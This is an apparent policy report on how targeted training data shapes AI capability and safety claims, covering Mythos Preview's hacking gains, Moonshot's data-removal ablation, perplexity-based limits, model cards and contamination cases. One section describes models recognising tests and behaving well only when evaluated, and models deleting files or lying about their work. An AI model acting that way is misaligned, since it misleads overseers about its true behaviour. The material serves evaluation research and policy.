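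The pattern is weaker evidence of targeted training than it may seem, because hacking consists largely of understanding and writing code. A model that got much better at programming should also get better at hacking, as Anthropic said its model did. Millidge did not discuss Anthropic's denial, which would be hard to reconcile with large-scale training on attacks. His argument shows that targeted training was feasible and would have worked, but not that Anthropic did it.

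### What the size of the jump can settle

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index of cyber ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) places Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of the index measures exploitation (how well a model can use a known flaw), and Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation.

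It drew a less confident conclusion about how much better the model was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so the rise may simply reflect much more searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An assessor who attributed the whole rise to the model would be wrong, and information about its training data could not correct that mistake.

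The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73 per cent of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

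These results do not show whether the jump came from general improvement or targeted practice, because either would produce one. The trend line also does not show what models achieve without targeted training, since the developers of the earlier models may have used some too.

A comparison with general ability is more informative. Anthropic later reported that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the earlier trend on its general index, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That puts the model about 0.43 years, or 5 months, ahead in general ability, compared with 7 months in hacking, and the interval around the hacking estimate easily includes 5 months. This gives some support to Anthropic's account, because large-scale practice on cyberattacks should have pushed hacking much further ahead than everything else. But the general score is very uncertain, Anthropic measured against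 its own models while Epoch AI measured against the whole field, and the general index may include hacking tests. Using the same method for both, and leaving hacking and programming tests out of the general index, would give a fairer comparison.

The first version of the model that outsiders tested was close to GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI, while the version that Project Glasswing's partners received in April was much stronger. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in AISI's new tests the model completed a second simulated attack, which the earlier version had failed, in 3 of 10 attempts. If both versions came from the same pretraining run, as seems likely, the difference came from later training, not the model's size. That fits Millidge's emphasis on reinforcement learning, but the later training could equally have been in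 general programming.

Anthropic could settle most of the dispute by disclosing how many of its RL environments rewarded the model for finding or exploiting security flaws, and how a version trained without those environments scored. An embedded assessor could check both figures without publishing the details.

### What each account implies for policy

The two accounts lead to different policies.

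| Question | Skill came from general gains | Skill came from practice on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| When will rivals have it? | When they catch up in programming and reasoning, whether or not they intend to | Soon after they decide to build the practice tasks |
| Can a weaker actor copy it with data alone? | No, it needs a much stronger model | Probably, starting from a good open-weight model |
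| Would leaving data out prevent it? | Hardly, unless the model also became worse at programming | To a large extent |
| Do limits on computing power help? | Yes, they delay rivals | Less, because the practice is comparatively cheap |
| What should governments watch? | General ability and large training runs | The building and sale of hacking practice tasks, and hacking scores out of line with general ability |

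The origin of Mythos Preview's jump in capability also affects when rivals are likely to match it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones and concluded that they could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. This assumes that Chinese developers repeat the jump after the usual delay. If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the American trend and Chinese developers followed that trend 7 months behind, they would match it after 14 months, around June 2027. Epoch AI's interval gives a range of February to December 2027. If practice tasks produced the jump, a rival with a good programming model could match it sooner. Millidge expected similar open models within about a year, because he thought practice tasks were scarcer than large models.

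IAPS recommended keeping export controls on computing power, which makes most sense if general progress matters most. It also warned that states could train systems for specific attacks, so it did not rely entirely on one explanation. Other measures are worth taking whichever explanation is right. Fixing known flaws faster and giving defenders early access, which Millidge also supported, both protect against a hacking model however it was developed. IAPS also wanted governments to test models themselves, because most evaluations rely mainly on what developers report.

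### What happened when Moonshot removed the data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, after removing material related to cyberattacks from its training. Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained with that material included. The same kind of ablation would help with Mythos Preview. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Moonshot removed the material from both the training text and the RL environments.

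The test measured how often a model could exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained on everything solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

The full version scored 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points higher than Kimi K3. Removing the cyberattack material lowered the score by 90.5 − 81 = 9.5 points, or about a sixth of that improvement. However, percentage points understate the loss near the top of the scale. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. The odds of success were about 0.5 to 1 for Kimi K3, 9.5 to 1 for the full version and 4.3 to 1 for the released version. Measured by the logarithm of the odds, the loss was just over a quarter of the improvement.

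Either way, most of the gain seems to have come from other training, presumably including programming. This supports the view that a developer can produce a strong hacking model without aiming for one, and suggests that filtering alone is a weak defence. The result also shows that targeted material can matter for the hardest tasks, which may be the most important for security.

It is still a single result on Moonshot's own test, and nobody outside the company has checked it. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro by adding much more training to Kimi K3. If it filtered only the added training, the released model could have kept whatever K3 had learned from cyberattack material in its own training data. A filter can also miss relevant text, such as ordinary records of programmers repairing security bugs. In either case, the experiment would understate how much the model's performance depends on such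 material. The test also covers exploitation but not the search for new flaws or long attacks on a network, which may depend on different training.

An outside test of both versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, an academic benchmark for exploiting known flaws, would show whether the small loss was peculiar to Moonshot's tasks. The British and American governments' AI institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on the same benchmark. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model.

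The result is weak evidence of how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, a different model from a different company, but it shows that Anthropic's account is plausible. Moonshot aimed only to avoid raising the limit of what freely available models can do, not to prevent the ability altogether. By its own figures it succeeded, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7 per cent, between the scores of Moonshot's two versions. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, and restoring the lost 9.5 points might require only the kind of data that Moonshot removed.

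### When training makes a model look safer

Targeted training can also lead assessors to underestimate a risk. Developers test how a model behaves as well as whether it has dangerous skills. For example, they check whether it deletes files it was told to leave alone or lies about its work. If the training included material resembling these tests, the model may behave well in them without behaving much better elsewhere.

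Suppose a developer finds that its model takes destructive actions in 12 per cent of test scenarios. It trains the model on several thousand practice scenarios written in the same style, and the rate falls to 1 per cent. In a different set of scenarios, taken from real use, the rate falls only from 12 to 9 per cent. Someone who saw only the first result would think the developer had almost eliminated the problem, but in the scenarios from real use the model is still destructive three-quarters as often as before. The calculation is the same as for the spreadsheet test, applied here to a safety improvement that mostly fails to transfer.

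The developer in this example acted reasonably. Correcting the failures that tests reveal is a large part of safety training, and a developer that refused to do it would release a worse model. The mistake is to keep using the same kind of test to measure the result. If Millidge is right that safety audits are a convenient source of practice tasks, the same problem could arise for tests of dangerous skills, where practice would make the model score higher and look more dangerous.

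A model may also learn to recognise tests. It could then behave well whenever a situation looks artificial, even in new tests that share no text with the training data, so neither searching for overlapping text nor running a held-out test in the same style would reveal the problem. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview by measuring whether the model's internal activity showed awareness of being tested even when its written reasoning did not. It also suppressed the internal representations of that awareness, which can show whether good behaviour depends on them. Finally, it searched training records for signs that the model was silently considering how its answers would be graded.

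Tests based on real work are harder for a model to distinguish from ordinary use. To test for destructive behaviour, Anthropic used both an artificial environment and a test built from records of sessions with Claude Code, its programming tool. A large difference between the results of two such tests would be a reason to distrust the better result.

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model "by essentially all available measures". Agreement between many measures is less reassuring if the developer also used them to guide training, just as a high mathematics score means less when the developer used that score to choose the training data. In a separate alignment risk update on the model, Anthropic discussed the risks of contamination or "Goodharting", in which a measure becomes unreliable because people have optimised for it. In the system card, Anthropic also acknowledged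 oversights that it found late in its evaluations, which had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too much on the model's written reasoning for monitoring.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, predicted that stronger models would show "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" and that the main current methods of auditing alignment would become less reliable (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

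A low score on a test of dangerous skills needs similar care. Mythos Preview did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on an automated biology test of evading synthetic DNA order screening, though it performed strongly on the other automated biology tests. A result like this could reflect a real weakness, missing training data or a reluctance to do the task. Anthropic tried to address reluctance by also testing a version without harmlessness safeguards and reporting the highest score. An evaluator can address missing data by fine-tuning the model on related material before testing it, as in the equal fine-tuning method. If a little fine-tuning raises the score a lot, the original score should not reassure anyone who expects attackers to be able to train the model.

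### Limits tied to one number

If developers can raise or lower any test score by choosing what to train on, a regulator might prefer to set limits on something more basic, such as pretraining loss. When Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure, he also asked developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

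Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss:

perplexity = e^L

L is the average loss per token, in natural logarithms. A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between that many equally likely tokens. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but said he did not know what they would be. Loss is useful for risk assessment mainly because a limit on it could apply before anyone had identified a danger, whereas a test can detect only the dangers its designers thought of.

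In his reply on 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, praised loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the number through their training setup and the evaluation format, and a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

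The figures in his reply support the first of these. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's general index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity before further training, general ability rose about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent interval, 35 to 75). If the same held for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, especially once a limit meant that developers could improve models only at fixed perplexity.

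Comparing companies is also difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code, so only the rates of change are comparable. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a total loss of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.2 tokens per word and the other uses 1.6, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. The second would seem much closer to the limit without being any better. Measuring loss per character on the same text would remove this difference.

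Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. In the forecasting case, a developer might train on text resembling the test sample to make its progress look faster. A limit on perplexity reverses the incentive, because a higher loss helps a developer stay within it. The developer could leave out text that resembles the sample and make up for the missing skills later with practice tasks. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look less capable than it is. Larsen and colleagues still thought a simple perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other proposals, and could be part of a larger system.

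Pachocki had anticipated some of this. As Larsen and colleagues note, he acknowledged that companies would be hard to compare under his proposal and that it neglected progress outside pretraining, and he suggested using measurements besides perplexity. He and Kaplan therefore disagree less than it may appear. Kaplan wanted to combine measures of general ability, of how well models can evade monitoring and of how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with other companies.

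Adding measures makes manipulation harder, but developers can influence most of them through their choice of training data. A company whose model is close to a limit on general ability could stop training it for the tests in the index and instead train it on similar work that the index does not cover. To detect this, whoever enforces the limit would need to know what the company had added to or removed from its training, including RL environments, since the last measurement.

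## What model cards and technical reports disclose now

Most outsiders can learn what a developer added to a model's training only from the model card or technical report. These documents usually cover tests and risks in far more detail than training data, and they rarely connect specific data to specific abilities.

### Model cards and datasheets

Both standard formats for this kind of documentation date from 2018, before general-purpose chatbots. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed the model card to tell users what a model was for and whether it worked equally well for different groups of people. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) counts nine sections in the format, including intended use, metrics, evaluation data and training data. The 2018 paper illustrated the format with a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.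 A smile detector has only one ability, and all its training data serves it, so there was no reason to ask which data served which ability.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that a model card's training data section mirror its evaluation data section where possible. Since developers are supposed to justify their choice of evaluation data, a developer who followed this advice fully would also explain why they chose each training dataset, which would reveal a lot of targeted data. But for developers who can't give that much detail, Mitchell and colleagues set a minimum that covers only how the data is distributed across factors such as demographic groups.

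A datasheet documents a dataset instead of a model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who proposed the format, wanted a dataset's creators to record why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it, and whether they had a specific task in mind. The last question comes closer to targeting, but the answer describes the creators' purpose, not that of a developer who later trains on the data. For example, a datasheet for an archive of online chess games would not reveal that OpenAI had selected games by players rated 1800 or higher for GPT-4. A developer that writes practice tasks for its own use also does not need to publish a datasheet.

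*A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) describes model cards and datasheets as complementary, because a model card can refer readers to datasheets for the data behind the model. A developer could meet the minimum standard for both without saying which data it added for which ability.

### A survey of 30 developers

For *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (ICML 2025), Zhang, Klyman and colleagues searched papers, technical reports and company websites for any account of train-test overlap from 30 developers. For each developer, they checked the latest flagship model with published test results as of September 2024.

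Zhang and colleagues scored each developer 1 or 0. A developer could earn a 1 by publishing its training data, since outsiders could then measure how much the data overlapped with public tests. Otherwise, it had to report the overlap for the public tests on which it gave scores, in enough detail to be meaningful, and clearly describe how it measured the overlap. Zhang and colleagues did not assess the quality of that method.

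Nine developers passed. EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI, Together AI and BigCode had published their data. OpenAI (for GPT-4), Meta (Llama 3.1), Alibaba (Qwen2) and Writer (Palmyra) had published an analysis, and Apple had described how it filtered test material out before training. Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other 20, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft and xAI, had published no analysis. (The paper's text puts the number that fell short at 23, but its table shows 21, which is what 9 out of 30 leaves.)

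The researchers then invited every developer with a score of 0 to object or provide more information, which produced new information about three models. They also tried to get developers to use the same tests, tools and scripts. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to a lack of incentives.

A pass did not guarantee that a developer's test scores were sound. GPT-4 passed, but according to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI had initially said that the model's Codeforces result was free of contamination, even though its performance collapsed on newer problems.

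### How overlap can be zero when targeting is heavy

Most developers measure overlap by looking for identical strings of words or characters in the training data and the test. Suppose a developer counts a test question as overlapping if any 13 consecutive words of it appear in the training data. For a test with 500 questions, the developer writes 50,000 practice questions in the same format on the same topics, then deletes the 40 that share 13 consecutive words with a test question. The developer can now truthfully report an overlap of 0 out of 500, even if training on the remaining practice questions raised the model's score by 30 points.

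Apple passed the survey because Zhang and colleagues accepted its filtering before training as an implicit report of zero overlap. That is reasonable for a survey of copying, but neither Apple's filtering nor the other developers' figures would show how much similar material remained in the training data.

String matching misses reworded or translated questions, and it is even harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where much of the text that shapes the model comes from its own attempts at practice tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that what a developer calls "the training set" may not cover every stage of training, so a figure for pretraining alone could omit the stage that included the targeted practice.

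Overlap can also be mistaken for targeting. Some tests draw their material from news articles, and training on the same articles produces overlap even if the developer never thought about the test. When the researchers searched The Pile, a public collection of training text, some matches were only stock phrases, such as the wording that introduces many questions in the American law school admission test. Such a match suggests that the data contains questions of the same kind, but doesn't show that a test question leaked. Zhang and colleagues say that a model's ability to generalise is what ultimately matters, and that researchers could extend the idea of overlap to whole tasks or subjects. That broader measure would come much closer to capturing targeted data, but nobody in their survey reported one.

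### What broader comparisons found

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

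In the index, no company, not even IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and Writer had all met the standard for disclosing this in the earlier survey by Zhang and colleagues. They may have disclosed less about their newer models, or the index may have set a higher standard.

The same uncertainty affects the fall in the average. Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored some companies for the first time. Part of the decline therefore comes from these changes, but part of it reflects less disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power its training took, and in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in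 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025.

The new indicators come closer to covering targeted data than the original model card did. They include how and why a company acquired its data and the five main sources of each kind, with separate indicators for public, licensed, user, human-made and synthetic data. A company could name a synthetic collection of mathematics problems as one of these sources. But the indicators group data by how the company got it rather than by the ability it was meant to improve, so a company could score highly without disclosing which data lay behind a particular result.

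Reports on dangerous abilities go into much more detail about testing. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks that McCaslin helped write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3 (April), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (June). Sixteen of the 23 criteria were each met, in part or in full, by at least one report, and none of the reports met the other seven. No report gave an example question, a full account of how the testers elicited the model's best performance, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have to withdraw its conclusion.

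Each report did much worse than the best practices of all three combined. For any single test, the o3 and Opus 4 reports met at most 11 of the applicable criteria, and the Gemini report met at most 5. The researchers chose companies that were among the leaders in this kind of transparency, so most others would presumably have done worse. The researchers acknowledge that scoring required judgement, though two of them usually scored each test independently and the companies had a chance to object.

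In one of their examples, a missing detail hid a difference between two models. OpenAI's o3 report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59 per cent, on a test of troubleshooting in virology. OpenAI had used a format with a single correct choice. When SecureBio, which created the test, used the harder format it recommends, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A reader of the original report would have concluded that the ability had stopped improving.

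STREAM does not cover training data, however. A developer could satisfy the whole checklist without disclosing that it had trained the model on virology troubleshooting, or had removed such material from its training data. The checklist does include results under alternative testing conditions, and a comparison of the model with and without relevant training data would be a natural addition.

### What individual documents contain

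The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes OpenAI's training data in one general paragraph, which lists the sources as the public internet, partners, and users, trainers and researchers. Readers cannot tell from this paragraph, or from the one in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview a month later, whether the developer added training aimed at mathematics, programming or hacking.

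OpenAI was more forthcoming about safety. It ran two tests of how well GPT-5.4 Thinking resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. It disclosed that both tests were splits of the data it had used for training, and so did not show how well the model would resist new attacks. This warning gives readers what they need to interpret the scores, and a similar one would be just as useful for a mathematics result.

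Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI said it had trained its agents to undo their own changes after long sessions while leaving users' work alone, and that GPT-5.4 Thinking did much better than earlier models on tests with long sessions. But here it did not say how closely the test sessions resembled the training sessions, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

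The table compares these documents with two earlier reports and two releases from July 2026.

| Document | Overlap between training data and tests | Training aimed at named tests or skills | Result with and without the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023 | Analysis published | Yes, with training questions from GSM8K and MATH | None for those questions |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024 | Analysis published | Yes, in an experiment with the same two training sets | Yes, for two model sizes |
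| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | No figures in the data section, but a warning about two safety tests | Several safety behaviours | None for those behaviours, only comparisons with earlier models |
| Cursor, Grok 4.5 announcement, July 2026 | One accidental overlap, without a figure | Broad areas such as software, science and office work | None, with the effect of the overlap "unclear" |
| *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, July 2026 | Sources listed, and a leak admitted | Yes, with reworded questions from 25 tests | Comparison with a model of the same design but a different data mixture |

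In 2023, OpenAI named two mathematics tests that it had trained for, but its 2026 data section names none. Meta's experiment is still the clearest model for others because Meta disclosed both the data and its effect. Moonshot's October 2026 comparison for hacking skills is a rare later example from a commercial developer. The evidence on Google is less direct. Google failed the 2024 survey for lack of detail, and neither Google nor Anthropic disclosed overlap adequately, according to the 2025 index.

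NVIDIA has become more open, while some other companies have become more secretive. It had published no overlap analysis for its model covered by the 2024 survey. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA used a large model to score answers during reinforcement learning (RL) to improve results on important chat benchmarks. For a later model, Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA says that it disclosed all the datasets and released the RL environments. Outsiders can therefore inspect the practice tasks, which is far more than OpenAI's card discloses.

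### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, which Epoch AI kept unpublished so that companies could not train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems. The same day, Epoch AI posted a new version of its FrontierMath paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support.

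The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to this acknowledgement in January 2025. It said that many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying, though they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

Epoch AI's primary statement on FrontierMath is *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch AI was preparing another 50 for which OpenAI would see only the problems. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. However, it said the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI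 company was the sponsor.

OpenAI had access to the problems but, according to Besiroglu, had promised verbally not to train on them. OpenAI staff went further and denied that the company had trained on anything derived from FrontierMath or aimed at it, or had used the test to guide the development of o3. This denial is unusually complete because it covers targeted data and choosing between model versions as well as copying. Several people on the forum had pointed out that a company could test many small models on the problems and keep whichever changes helped, without training on the problems themselves. But outsiders could not check either part of the denial. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score but said the group could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

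Readers learned from the disclosure what access OpenAI had, and Epoch AI committed to a separate set of problems and to telling future contributors about sponsors. But the disclosure came too late for the mathematicians who would have refused to take part, and for anyone who had already taken the o3 score as the result of a fully secret test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the connection became public only when OpenAI announced the record.

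Reactions were harsh. The economist Paul Romer wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. On LessWrong, one person who did not object to the funding or the access said that concealing them would make people distrust Epoch AI in future. The known consequences for OpenAI were smaller. It kept its access to the original problems and commissioned Epoch AI to write harder ones.

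### The footnote about CursorBench

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 with SpaceXAI, the former xAI. In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that an earlier snapshot of its code had entered the training data by accident. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's test for coding agents. Cursor said it did not know the exact effect and had removed the code from the data for future models. It also said it had left the CursorBench score out of the announcement while it worked on a larger update to the test.

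Cursor volunteered this information and withheld a score that would probably have made its model look better than it was. But Cursor's product page for Grok 4.5 had a chart that, according to its caption, included CursorBench results. A buyer who read only that page might not have known about the problem.

The footnote also doesn't let readers separate the effect of the accidental snapshot from that of the Cursor data included on purpose. Cursor said in the same announcement that the training data contained trillions of tokens of Cursor data, recording how users and agents work with code. Epoch AI describes CursorBench as a set of tasks taken from real sessions in Cursor's editor. Cursor may well have kept the test sessions out of training, but the rest of that data would still have given the model practice on similar tasks. The snapshot may therefore have contributed less to the model's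 advantage than the data Cursor included deliberately.

The newsletter *Model Drop* complained that Cursor had buried the admission in a footnote and that SpaceXAI had published no model card. It otherwise treated the matter as one weakness among several, alongside a score of 53 per cent on the coding test DeepSWE, compared with 70 for Claude Fable 5. Cursor continued to publish results on its own test. Its *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the model scored 46.3 per cent on a new version, CursorBench 4.0, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 51.8, and refers readers to an official model card. The accident and its disclosure seem to have done the company little harm.

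### Test questions in an open dataset

The developers of Soofi S, the German-English model with the contamination incident, had disclosed targeted data from the start. They included a collection called QA-base in the last phase of the model's main training. It was supposed to contain reworded questions from the training sets of 25 standard tests, in English and German, and made up about 0.05 per cent of the data for that phase, or 3.3 billion tokens. The team compared it with similar material in the training of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, so this practice is evidently common among open models.

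Outsiders who examined the published data found that QA-base also contained reworded questions from GPQA itself. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) explains that the team's software selected data by the label "train". GPQA has no separate training set on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets, and all its test questions there have that label by default. A full audit then found the same problem with three other tests, which the team had not used to evaluate the model.

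The model's score on the affected GPQA questions had risen from 32.3 to 43.4 per cent during training. The team didn't suspect a leak because there was no sudden jump and scores on other tests had risen in much the same way. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* notes that the score was 9.6 points above that of Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same design, and credits the science results mainly to a late training phase rich in reasoning. That may be partly right, since the two models' training differed in many ways. But the leak is an obvious alternative explanation, and its contribution to the 9.6 points can't be determined without a version trained on clean data.

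The team removed GPQA from its evaluation and recalculated the averages for all 16 models it had compared, and the ranking did not change. It also withdrew a group of results it had called held-out, a term it had used for tests that played no part in its experiments with data. That is a weaker protection than keeping the questions out of training. The team now compares its training data with every test question instead of relying on labels.

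Openness made this correction possible. A closed developer whose software used the same labels could have made the same mistake, and outsiders would have seen only a good GPQA score. String matching would probably not have helped them, since the questions were reworded and some were in German. The project's members made a similar argument in their defence, and The Decoder reports that they published about 152,000 individual results for others to check. Another test on secret questions confirmed the results, but Ellamind, the company that ran it, belongs to the consortium.

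### Whether openness was punished

The Soofi team lost one of its best science results, had to revise its report within two weeks of release, and read about its mistake in the press, all of which a closed developer would have avoided. Yet the model kept its place in the ranking, and the episode gave outsiders more reason to trust the remaining scores. Cursor gave up one favourable number and received a few critical remarks. Epoch AI, which disclosed the relevant facts only after others had begun to ask, drew accusations of dishonesty.

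These cases suggest that early disclosure harms a developer less than late disclosure, but they can't show that it harms a developer less than silence, because they include only mistakes that became public. If ten other developers trained on GPQA by accident and never found out, or found out and said nothing, they kept their scores and their reputations. The survey results also suggest that silence may not hurt developers much, since 20 of 30 published no overlap analysis and continued to advertise results on public tests.

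But the incentives differ between markets. In the 2025 index, the three highest scores went to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues found that five large developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, clustered in the middle of the ranking, and suggested that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Business customers may be asking questions about training data that consumers do not. If so, large buyers could get developers to disclose more about targeted data by making disclosure a condition of purchase.

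## What the law requires developers to disclose

No disclosure rule in the European Union or California requires a developer to tell the public that a claimed ability came from targeted training data. EU officials can obtain much of that information in confidence. General laws against misleading claims also apply to AI developers, but they mostly cover what a developer says and only sometimes what it omits.

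| Rule | Who sees the information | Status | Would it reveal targeted data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary of training content | Everyone | Enforceable since August 2026 | Rarely, because it covers sources and not purposes |
| EU technical documentation | Officials on request, with a smaller part for business customers | Enforceable since August 2026 | Probably, if officials request the right items |
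| EU safety report on the most advanced models | The AI Office, with at most a summary for the public | Enforceable since August 2026 | Probably, but only in outline |
| California's AB 2013 | Everyone | In force since January 2026, under appeal | Only if the developer chooses to be specific |
| California's SB 53 | Everyone | In force since January 2026 | No, but it bans some misleading statements about risk |

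### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The summary must cover every stage of training, and open models are not exempt.

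The provider lists its data by source, such as public datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. It does not have to explain what any source was used for or give the exact proportions. It only has to give the total amount of text as one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

A provider must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type, so small sources can go unnamed. For a provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. A public set of exercises the size of OLMo 2's, at 6.5 billion tokens, would make up 0.065 per cent and need only a general description. If the provider generated the exercises itself, it would tick a box for synthetic text and identify the model that wrote them. The template does not mention RL environments.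 They probably belong under "other sources", which the provider describes in its own words.

The Commission chose this level of detail so that providers could keep the specifics of how they curate data and train their models confidential. It also knew that providers select data to raise scores. The instructions for the section on removing illegal content exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", and no other section covers these practices. The summary mainly serves copyright holders and people whose personal data may be in the training set, although the Commission also hoped it would help researchers evaluate a model's limitations.

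When a provider releases a modified version of an existing model, the summary for that version may cover only the extra data. This rule could expose targeted data by accident. If a company released a mathematics version of a general model, for example, the mathematical material would be easy to notice in such a short list.

### What EU officials and business customers can see

Providers must also keep technical documentation that they do not publish. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the Act, includes a form for it. The form, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), has an entry of about 300 words on how the provider obtained and selected its data, including how it generated synthetic data, and another of about 200 words on how and why it made the key design choices in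 training. Full answers would reveal most targeted training in outline, but no entry links data to a particular test score.

Only national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can see those two entries. They must request the information, state a purpose, ask only for what is strictly necessary, and keep what they receive confidential. Companies that build products on the model get less detail, but they get it without having to ask. It includes the type and broad origin of the data and a general account of how the provider processed it.

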